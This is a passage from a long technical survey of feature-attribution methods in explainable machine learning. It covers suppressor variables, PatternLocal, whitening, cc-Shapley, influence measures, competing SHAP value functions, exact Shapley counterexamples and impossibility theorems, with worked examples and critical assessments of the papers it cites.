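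The Pattern score of X2 is zero only if the model removes the noise completely. Suppose a poorly trained model uses only X1 in the example with X1 = Y − X2. Its output still contains X2 as noise, so this score is −Var(X2). X2 therefore has a nonzero score for a model that ignores it, although it scores 0 for the model that uses it. Haufe and colleagues say only that the approach and its successors have the association property under certain conditions, and one of these is evidently that the model fits well.

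### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this approach to individual decisions by more complicated models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model around the instance, for example with LIME. It then applies this approximation to the training data and scores each variable by

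Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where ỹ is the output of the approximation and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. Cases near the instance count for more in the covariance and variance. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the model.

The PatternLocal paper illustrates the method with three inputs, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent and normally distributed, and s1 and s2 have variance 1. The target is the sign of s1·s2. The best classifier removes d by computing (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). When s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the gradient of this product is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x3 has the largest weight. The PatternLocal scores are proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

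This calculation assumes that the variables are correlated near the instance as they are in the whole dataset. That is reasonable for a large neighbourhood but not for a very small one, where weighting by distance leaves the cases spread equally in all directions. The correlations then disappear, and the scores become proportional to −1, 2 and 3 again. The neighbourhood therefore has to be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate, but large enough for the variables to remain correlated.

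Gjølbye and colleagues tested 11 methods, including PatternLocal, on 40,000 images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark, where the pixels that carry information are known, and on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. On the benchmark, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other methods in most of the nonlinear tasks. The exception was a task in which the shapes to be recognised moved and rotated on a correlated background, where simple edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better. All the methods would probably work less well in practice, because the researchers used the known answers to tune each method's settings. PatternLocal also needs training data close to the instance being explained, and the inputs have to line up from one case to the next, as they do in standardised medical scans but not in everyday photos.

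### Whitening the data

Researchers can also change the data instead of the explanation method. Whitening replaces the variables with linear combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of whitening and a related method, partial regression. They used 16 explanation methods and three types of model on images of 8 × 8 pixels.

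Three of the four kinds of whitening treat all the pixels together, and they brought the average accuracy of the explanations nearly to the level reached on images with uncorrelated backgrounds. The fourth, Cholesky whitening, processes the pixels one after another in a fixed order and helped less. Partial regression, which subtracts from each variable the part that the others predict, also helped less than those three. The improvements were not consistent across explanation methods.

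With only two variables, however, partial regression is the only one of the five that removes the suppressor's weight. In the correlated-noise example, it turns x1 into x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2, which is already the best classifier, so the model gives x2 no weight. But x2 still affects predictions, because it is now subtracted during data preparation, where an explanation of the model won't show it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no "fundamental protection" against suppressors receiving scores. If the data contain more underlying signals than variables, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative signals. It also removes only linear relationships.

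### What an auditor needs to know

The obvious objection to all these remedies is that the model does use the suppressor, and the people responsible for the model need to know that. An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how much can depend on it. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. The reading is

85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise,

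where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The disease affects 15% of patients, whatever they ate.

Suppose the reading is 125. From these figures, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, but about 3% if they ate 60 grams. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, so the association property requires it to score zero. Yet a patient who misremembers breakfast, or a clerk who types the wrong number, can reverse the diagnosis. A hospital given an explanation that scored breakfast as unimportant might reasonably stop checking the recorded amount.

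A suppressor can also stop working. If the laboratory changed to a test that food doesn't affect, the model would keep subtracting an effect that no longer existed. *Feature salience* acknowledges that using a watermark purely as a suppressor may make a model perform worse, but distinguishes this from using the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

Suppressors are important when judged by accuracy. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* describes a consensus that a variable's importance should at least be related to how much predictive power it adds to the model. In the correlated-noise example, using x2 removes about three quarters of the errors. The association property can't account for this because it depends only on the data, so it permits the same scores whether or not a model uses x2.

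Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a regulator worried about discrimination and a doctor worried about misleading correlations need different answers, and that no single explanation can give all three. They also point out that a nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model does not by itself show why the model uses it. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or to remove the effect of sex from another variable, such as a biased test.

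That is a good reason to tell the regulator more than the weight, but reporting a zero would hide the fact that the model uses sex at all. The association property is therefore convincing for scores that people will read as statements about the target, but too strict for every sense of importance. It is also less useful outside textbook examples, because real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target, and the property allows any score for a variable with even a slight association. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score in that case is unclear.

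### Variables that matter only in combination

The property works less well when inputs interact. Suppose the target in the running example always equals the classifier's output, and all eight inputs are equally likely. As before, knowing x1 alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so x1 is independent of the target. The property therefore requires x1 to have a score of zero, even though x1 is the switch.

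We can score each variable at (1, 0, 1) by how much its value alone changes the expected target. The scores are 0 for x1, −1/4 for x2 and +1/4 for x3. By contrast, x1 is relevant at this instance and x3 is irrelevant under the definitions based on changing variables or guaranteeing the decision.

This is a problem for the group because one purpose it discusses is finding unknown genes that cause a disease in combination. If none of the genes is informative by itself, a method with the association property can't report any of them. Asking instead whether a variable is associated with the target once the others are known doesn't help. In the running example x1 meets that condition, but so does X2 in the example with X1 = Y − X2.

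The group's papers treat such cases differently. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions out of their analysis and say that complex settings need clearer definitions of importance. Gjølbye and colleagues consider PatternLocal correct to score x1 and x2 in their example. But the target in that example is the sign of s1·s2, so each variable on its own is independent of the target, and scoring them violates the association property.

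Martin and Haufe say that "univariate importance is insufficient". Their example is the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1. It doesn't work as printed, because x1 alone is associated with the product, which is always 0 when x1 = 0 and averages 1/2 when x1 = 1. The example works if the values are −1 and 1.

Their remedy is a causal version of the Shapley value called cc-Shapley. It measures what we learn about the target Y from observing a variable Xⱼ when the other variables in a set S have been fixed by an intervention, written do(S):

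E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The usual Shapley weights then combine the results for different sets. In the diabetes example, if a doctor fixed the patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or on diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate would then not help predict diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. The accuracy gained from knowing about breakfast counts toward glucose's score instead.

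In the running example, suppose the three inputs cause the target and don't affect one another. Fixing an input then has the same effect as observing it, and cc-Shapley gives the ordinary SHAP values of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. The switch x1 gets a nonzero score even though it is independent of the target. Martin and Haufe's proof of the association property excludes this case by assuming that every causal connection between a variable and the target also produces a statistical association, which is not true of pure interactions.

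Martin and Haufe also tested the method on a simulated diabetes dataset that included body mass index (BMI). Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, while cc-Shapley associated it with a higher risk, which was the relationship built into the simulation. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley stayed closer to the results for each protein alone. The method is difficult to use in practice because it requires knowing the causal relations between the variables. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a variable and a set of other variables. The scores generally don't satisfy completeness.

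### Influence from labelled data alone

An auditor may have a record of past decisions but no access to the model that made them. The monotone influence measures of Sliwinski and colleagues are designed for this situation. They use labelled cases and never query the model, so they too measure a relationship in the data. Their six axioms are:

- Adding the same amounts to every case changes no score.
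- Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the scores in the same way.
- Scores change continuously as the data change.
- Swapping the two labels changes no score.
- Adding a case with a higher value of a variable never lowers that variable's score if the case has the same label as the instance, and never raises it if the label is different.
- If the labels of the other cases are random, every variable has an expected score of zero.

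Sliwinski and colleagues justify the fifth axiom, monotonicity, with a loan example. Suppose a bank appears to have refused someone a loan because of old age. This explanation is strengthened by finding older people whom the bank also refused and weakened by finding older people whom it accepted.

The only measures that satisfy all six axioms have the form

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · σ(x, y),

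where the sum runs over all the other cases y, σ is 1 if x and y have the same label and −1 if they don't, and α is any function of distance that is never negative. To see why, consider a dataset with only one other case. The first two axioms and monotonicity require the scores to point along the line between the two cases, towards the other case if the labels match and away from it if they differ. The fourth and sixth axioms make these two effects equal in size. The proof then extends the result to larger datasets by adding one case at a time.

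The axioms don't determine α, and the choice affects the scores. In the running example, equal weights gave scores of 0, −2 and −2. Sliwinski and colleagues use α = 1/d² in their experiments, where d is a case's distance from the instance. With these weights, the scores are 2/3, −5/3 and −4/3. The switch now has some influence because the closest cases count for more.

Giving more weight to nearby cases can also give suppressors nonzero scores again. In the correlated-noise example, take an instance for which the two classes are equally likely. With plenty of data and a small neighbourhood, its influence scores become proportional to the weights of the best classifier, so the suppressor x2 gets a nonzero score. A method can therefore violate the association property even if it never queries the model.

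The measures have other limits. They need variables with a natural order, which excludes variables such as profession. The rotation axiom treats distances along all variables as comparable, so measuring age in months instead of decades can change the scores. The measures also don't capture joint effects, and they need many cases similar to the instance. In a dataset of 12,156 pictures of happy and sad faces, the scores for one happy face sensibly picked out a bright mouth with dark corners, but the scores for a tilted face were meaningless because few pictures were similar to it.

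The most serious problem for an audit is that Sliwinski and colleagues' measure can assign influence to a variable the algorithm does not use. This happened with data from the Chicago police, who used an algorithm to score people from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting. The algorithm used eight variables. Sliwinski and colleagues adapted their measure to numerical scores and applied it to 14. For one person with a score of 346, age had the largest influence (−66.35), followed by the year of last contact with the police (45.32) and race (38.55). Neither of the last two was an input to the algorithm. Race had an influence because it was correlated with variables that the algorithm did use. As Sliwinski and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor would need access to the algorithm to establish that race was not an input.

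## What stands in for the variables left out

In the Chicago audit, race had a score even though it was not an input to the police algorithm. Shapley values can also credit a variable that a model never uses, depending on the value function, because Shapley's formula only divides up the numbers that function produces. Researchers who agree on the formula can therefore give the same decision different scores, and much of the dispute over SHAP is about which value function to use.

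### Four value functions

Let S be the set of known variables. There are four common choices for v(S):

- With a fixed baseline, v(S) is the output when the variables in S have their actual values and the others have the values of one reference input.
- The marginal expectation is the average output when the other variables take their values from a random case in the data, whether or not that case resembles the instance. Some papers call it interventional.
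- The conditional expectation is the average output over only those cases that match the instance on every variable in S. Some papers call it observational.
- Under sufficiency, v(S) is 1 if fixing the variables in S guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, as in the sufficiency game.

Changing the baseline can change which variables get credit. For the running example at (1, 0, 1), an all-zero baseline gives scores of −1/2, 0 and +1/2, while an all-one baseline gives 0, −1 and 0, so x2 goes from a score of zero to the only nonzero score. Marginal scores are the average of the baseline scores when each case in the data is used as the baseline. With eight equally likely inputs, this average is −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, as before.

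Marginal and conditional expectations are equal when the variables are independent. For an example where they differ, suppose again that x3 is always the opposite of x2 and the four remaining inputs are equally likely.

| Value function | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Marginal expectation | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Conditional expectation | −1/3 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
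| Sufficiency over all eight inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sufficiency over the four possible inputs | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The score of x3 changes sign between the marginal and conditional rows. Under the conditional expectation, learning that x3 = 1 also reveals that x2 = 0, so x3 is as good as x2 at predicting an output of 0. The conditional scores are −1/2 times the scores in the last row, so the average and the guarantee divide the credit in the same proportions here if we leave out impossible inputs. The proportions differ if we include those inputs, because x3 then gets +1/8 from the average and 0 from the guarantee.

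### A copied variable

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an even simpler example. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x1 is a fair coin flip and x2 always equals x1. For the instance (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the scores for x1 and x2 must add up to the difference, 1/2.

With conditional expectations, learning either variable reveals the other and raises the expected output to 1. Each variable adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 1/4. With marginal expectations, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 a coin flip, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Since x2 adds nothing in either order, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0.

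Scores based on sufficiency differ in the same way. If all four combinations of x1 and x2 count, only x1 guarantees the output, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) count, either variable alone guarantees the output, so each scores 1/2.

Under conditional expectations, a nonzero score for x2 therefore isn't evidence that the model uses x2. Shapley's null-variable axiom doesn't rule out a nonzero score for a variable the model ignores, although Janzing and colleagues point out that people who rely on the axiom usually care about the model.

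### Setting an input by hand

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal expectations by distinguishing a fact about the world from the number someone enters into the model. An applicant's real income may affect their debts, but the number in the income field doesn't affect the number in the debts field. The fields affect only the output. If we overwrite some of them and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution. In the do(...) notation for interventions,

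E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where X_rest contains the remaining variables of a random case. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The argument requires no knowledge of how income and debts affect each other in real life.

Contrary to the usual account of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues consider Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition wrong and the marginal approximation to it right. They therefore advise against changing the software to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately, and they note that SHAP's method for tree models had already changed to match their view.

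Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and defined a variable's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from its average. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 variables in a dataset of smartphone movements and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. Marginal scores came closer to the correct ones than conditional scores did. But for a linear model, this product is the marginal Shapley value, so the result follows from how they defined the correct score.

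In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) also argues against conditional expectations. Suppose a model returns β·x2, and x1 and x2 have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of x1 is then ρ·β·x1/2, although the model does not use x1. Rozenfeld shows that this score is the average of the scores under two causal assumptions. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets all the credit for what they share, and if x2 causes x1, x1 gets none. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and is "fundamentally flawed".

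That conclusion goes too far. With two variables, every Shapley value is an average over two orders of arrival, but those orders need not represent causal directions. An observer with partial information should also predict the conditional expectation, and can learn something about x2 from x1 without believing that one causes the other. Rozenfeld's argument does show that conditional scores are not causal effects.

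### Inputs that cannot occur

The argument for conditional expectations is that they never test the model on impossible inputs. Marginal expectations do, for example when they combine values from different people into a licensed driver under 16. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that is at least partly fixable, because it comes from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly.

When x2 is a copy of x1, a model that returns x1, one that returns x2 and one that returns x1·x2 all give the same output on every input that can occur.

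| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x1·x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Marginal scores distinguish these models only by their outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Those inputs never occur, so more data would not help. Nothing in training favoured one model over another, so which variable gets the credit may be accidental. It can also be deliberate, as with the classifiers described earlier, which were built to switch to artificial variables on unrealistic inputs to hide their reliance on race.

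However, a user may want to know which of two matching variables the model reads. If a bank suspects that its model reads postcode when it should read income, and the two match perfectly, marginal scores can show which one the model uses, but conditional scores can't. According to Rozenfeld, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends marginal expectations for explaining a model and conditional ones for exploring relationships in the data. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully cover a user who wants to know how a model behaves on real applicants, because that question is about both the model and the data.

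### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also defines the value function by setting variables, but in the world rather than in the model's input fields. Setting a variable changes the variables it affects but not its own causes. The value function is the model's expected output after these changes.

One example is a model that receives temperature and season as inputs but predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Marginal scores are the same for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, although that temperature is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

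Suppose the yearly average temperature is 12°C, the autumn average 15°C and the winter average 4°C. Each degree adds 100 rentals, so the prediction for both days is 100 above average.

| Method | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Causal | +150 | −50 | −400 | +500 |
| Causal, season always first | +300 | −200 | −800 | +900 |

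In the causal rows, season gets credit because it changes the expected temperature. For the winter day, setting only the season lowers the expected prediction by 800. If we already know the temperature, setting the season changes nothing. Season's credit is the average of these two changes, −400.

Heskes and colleagues divide each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is how much the expected output changes when the variable takes its actual value but the unknown variables keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Here the effect of season is entirely indirect. Marginal scores contain only direct effects, so a root cause that acts only through other inputs, such as a genetic marker, gets a score of zero.

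For the bike model, conditional expectations give the same scores as the causal method. The scores differ when the causal direction is reversed. Suppose a model predicts hotel occupancy from season and ignores temperature. Observing a warm day makes summer more likely, so temperature generally has a nonzero conditional score. But heating the air would not change the season, so temperature's causal score is 0. The same difference appears when two variables share a cause. Suppose a genetic predisposition leads to both obesity and sleep apnoea, and neither affects the other. In a model that uses only sleep apnoea, obesity then generally has a nonzero conditional score but a causal score of 0.

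Heskes and colleagues support their choice with psychological research suggesting that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. This is a good reason to describe 13°C in January as warm, but it doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, who ask how the number in the season field affects the output. In the bike model that number has no effect, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to remove the field.

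The method needs a causal model of the inputs, although a partial ordering of groups of variables is enough in practice. It also doesn't specify which orders to use. Heskes and colleagues say that the last two rows of the table may suit different contexts, and that in a chain of events people often give most of the credit to the root cause. But always counting the cause first can give unequal scores to variables that play the same role in the model. Take a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. When the output is 1, each variable scores 1/4. If we declare that x1 comes before x2, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even if x1 has no effect on x2. Causal Shapley values that average over both orders stay at 1/4 each.

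Rozenfeld welcomes causal information, arguing that a method without it still makes causal assumptions that users don't see. This is right about any score that people will read as advice about the world, but a score that describes only the input fields needs no such assumptions.

### Five kinds of failure

Marques-Silva and his co-authors object to SHAP even when all the variables are independent, so that marginal and conditional expectations agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare exact SHAP scores with relevance, meaning membership in an abductive explanation. They list five kinds of failure:

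- An irrelevant variable has a nonzero score.
- An irrelevant variable has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one.
- A relevant variable has a score of zero.
- In the same decision, an irrelevant variable has a nonzero score and a relevant one has a score of zero.
- An irrelevant variable has the largest score of all, ignoring signs.

The running example is one of their test functions with the variables renamed. At (1, 0, 1), x3 is irrelevant but scores +1/8. At (1, 1, 1), all three variables are relevant, but the switch x1 scores 0, while x2 scores 3/8 and x3 scores 1/8. x1 scores 0 because learning its value raises the expected output by 1/4 if we know only x2, lowers it by 1/4 if we know only x3, and has no effect otherwise. The two changes have equal weight, so they cancel.

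A four-variable function shows all of these failures except the last. If x3 = 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. If x3 = 1, the output is x1 when x4 = 0 and x2 when x4 = 1. At (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0 and the scores of x1 through x4 are −1/8, −1/3, +1/12 and 0. So x3 gets a nonzero score although it is irrelevant, and x4 gets a score of 0 although it belongs to the abductive explanation {x2, x4}.

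Another four-variable function gives an irrelevant variable the largest score. The output is 1 only if x4 = 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the first three variables guarantee this whatever x4 is. They score about −0.12 each, while x4 scores about +0.17. Huang and Marques-Silva warn against concluding from the positive sign that x4 could help change the decision. Changing x4 can't help, because x4 already has the value that an output of 1 requires. The score is positive because learning that x4 = 1 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

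These examples use exact scores calculated from complete tables, so estimation error is not the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* contrasts this with earlier criticism, which mostly concerned the approximations in practical tools.

Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that such failures exist for functions with arbitrarily many variables. To make a relevant variable score zero, for example, they take two copies of any non-constant function, give each copy its own variables, and add a switch that selects between them. If both copies have the same input values and output 1, the switch is relevant but its effects cancel. The running example is the smallest case, with one variable per copy.

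The proofs don't show that failures are common. For five variables, this construction guarantees only 14 functions in which a relevant variable scores zero, out of about 4.3 billion. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their lower bounds as loose and leave the real frequencies for later research. NeurIPS, which published SHAP in 2017, rejected their paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage people to read the public reviews.

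### A deciding variable that scores zero

The clearest counterexample, from *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), is a model with two variables and numerical outputs, where a is any nonzero number.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6a |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2a |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** |

At (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, so x2 makes no difference. With all four inputs equally likely, the expected output is 1 − a if we know nothing, 1 if we know x1, 1 + a if we know x2, and 1 if we know both. Learning x1 adds a when it comes first and subtracts a when it comes second, so its score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Learning x2 adds 2a when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is a.

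Averaging the scores over the four baselines gives the same result. The scores of x1 and x2 are 2a and 4a against the baseline (0, 0), −2a and 0 against (0, 1), and both 0 against the other two. The averages are 0 and a. The average for x1 is zero because x1 raised the output relative to (0, 0) and lowered it by the same amount relative to (0, 1).

The exact zero depends on carefully chosen numbers, but the misleading order of the scores does not. If we change 1 − 6a to 1 − 5a, x1 scores −a/8 and x2 scores 7a/8, so x1 still has a much smaller score even though it fixes the output.

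Létoffé and colleagues show that the failures also occur when a model's inputs and outputs are continuous. Their example has two variables that range from −1/2 to 3/2. If x1 is at least 1/2, the output is x1. Otherwise it is x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2, and x2 − 2 if it isn't. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees an output of 1, but x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/2. They also construct a model with the same scores whose output changes at a limited rate, so it never jumps. The failures therefore don't depend on abrupt decisions or on treating class labels as numbers.

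Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. An expected output depends on all the inputs that agree with the instance on the known variables, including inputs that get a different decision. Someone designing a model can change its outputs on those inputs to move the scores almost at will, without changing what guarantees the decision. Their position is narrower than the 2023 title suggests, since they now recommend Shapley values with the sufficiency value function. In the two-variable model, this function gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

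They also consider baselines inadequate. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x2 scores twice as high as x1. With (0, 1), x2 scores 0 and x1 receives the entire score. A baseline can therefore give scores that agree with relevance, but a user who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to pick that one.

### SHAP and nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with the sufficiency value function by sampling orders in which the variables are added. They compared it with SHAP on 11 datasets, using 20 instances from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 50 from each of the others. nuSHAP checked sufficiency only on the inputs that SHAP had sampled.

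They compared the rankings by rank-biased overlap. With their settings, this measure is a weighted sum of the shares of variables that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to top five, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. It is 0 when the top fives have nothing in common. The table gives the average overlap when SHAP's scores are ranked with and without their signs.

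| Dataset | Variables | Model | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 |
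| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ignoring the signs when ranking variables is fairer, because nuSHAP never gives a negative score. A ranking that keeps the signs puts the variables that lowered the output most at the bottom.

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools and that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. The results for iris and mux6 don't fit that description. Identical rankings would score only 0.97, because the five weights add up to 31/32, or 0.94 for iris, which has four variables. This explains why the overlap is never 1, which the researchers found surprising. The highest reported values are 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, which suggests that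 the rankings sometimes matched perfectly.

The evidence is best for corral and mux6. Each has six binary variables, giving 64 possible inputs, and SHAP's samples contained nearly all of them. nuSHAP's sufficiency checks were therefore almost exact for both, and SHAP ran in its exact mode. The average overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7 show that the two value functions often rank variables differently even when sampling has almost no effect.

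For the larger datasets, the guarantee is much weaker because it covers only the sampled inputs. On the dna dataset, nuSHAP checked about 2,757 inputs on average, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 180 variables. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not describe the model accurately, which weakens their claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. Because the experiment uses nuSHAP as the standard of correctness, it can show that the tools disagree but not which is right.

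### Distance from the average

Létoffé and colleagues quote a published defence of SHAP in which Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik cite the method's wide use, its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé's group rightly answers that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

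A better defence is that SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the variables, whereas an abductive explanation identifies what guarantees the output. Janzing and colleagues use this point to answer Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint that SHAP violates symmetry. The complaint concerns the model x1 + x2 at (2, 2), where each variable is independently 1 or 2. The two scores differ if one variable is 2 more often than the other. If x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 in 10%, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, which is reasonable because x2 is much further from its average.

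This defence works well for the nonzero scores of irrelevant variables. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it disagrees with relevance, as the +1/8 for x3 does, but +1/8 is the correct value of the quantity SHAP is defined to compute.

The defence is less successful for scores of zero. In the two-variable model, x1 changes the expected output by *a* in one order and by −*a* in the other. Zero is the correct average, but someone who sees only the average can't distinguish x1 from a variable that the model ignores. The counterexamples therefore refute Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that Shapley scores reflect any effect on the output.

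Some of the failures go away if we explain a more suitable quantity. In the two-variable model, we can replace the output with 1 if it equals 1 and 0 otherwise, so that we explain why the output is 1 instead of something else. SHAP then gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. The same change fixes an example from Létoffé and colleagues, where the classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7 and SHAP gives the only relevant variable a score of 0. It can't fix the running example, because the outputs there are already 0 and 1.

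*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the counterexamples are artificial. It says that some publicly available classifiers show the same failures, and that defenders of Shapley values should identify families of classifiers for which the scores provably don't mislead. That demand is fair if users treat the scores as a test of relevance. But the later papers extend the standard to numerical outputs, where even linear models fail it. Suppose a model adds points for income to points for savings, and an applicant has exactly the average income. SHAP gives income a score of 0. This counts as a failure because income is relevant, since the total isn't guaranteed unless we fix income. Yet an average income explains none of the difference between this applicant's total and the average total.

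## What a score allows a user to conclude

Users often read scores as predictions of what would happen if a variable changed, but several theorems limit when that is justified. For example, if a model adds points for income, an applicant with an average income gets a SHAP score of 0 for income. That score is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but a higher income would still raise the applicant's total.

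### One variable

In a model with a single variable x and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be f(1) − f(0), because no other variable can account for part of the difference. These two outputs don't determine how f behaves around 1, so a user can't infer that behavior from the score.

| f(x) | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 |
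| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 |
| x² − x | 0 | 1 |

The first three functions have the same score, although a small increase in x raises the first, barely affects the second and lowers the third. The last has a score of 0 even though its output is rising. Averaging over many baselines doesn't fix this, because the score still depends on outputs far from x = 1.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this to models with any number of variables. Their user wants to know how the output responds when one variable moves by up to δ from its actual value and the others stay fixed. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling, and must choose between them from the scores alone. The theorem has four assumptions:

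- The scores are complete, with the average output over the baseline distribution as the reference output.
- They are linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The variable has a continuous range of values, and the baseline gives some probability to values more than δ away from the actual one.
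- The class of possible models is rich enough. It includes functions that have either behaviour near the instance and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can.

Let specificity be the user's lowest probability of being right about any model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing here means ignoring the scores and choosing the second behaviour with probability τ. This gives a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher total, but that doesn't mean users will be wrong half the time about the models they encounter in practice.

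The proof needs only models that use one variable. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual value is 1 and δ = 0.1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, one model equals x and the other equals 2 − x. Both output 1 at x = 1, so x has a score of 1 − f(0) in each. Between 0 and 0.9, each model can follow a straight line to any chosen value of f(0). Setting f(0) = 0 gives both a score of 1, and setting f(0) = −4 gives both a score of 5. All other variables score 0 in both models. Any rule based on the scores therefore gives the same answer for both models, so the probability that it is right about one equals the probability that it is wrong about the other.

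Some summaries overstate this result. Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, as does Integrated Gradients for suitable models, but Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say the result proves that these two properties cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

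### Recourse and spurious variables

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks and show that a user relying on the scores is not guaranteed to do better than guessing in either. The first task is recourse, or finding what someone could change to get a better result, which requires the user to decide whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output. The second is finding spurious variables, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which requires the user to decide whether the output responds to the variable at all.

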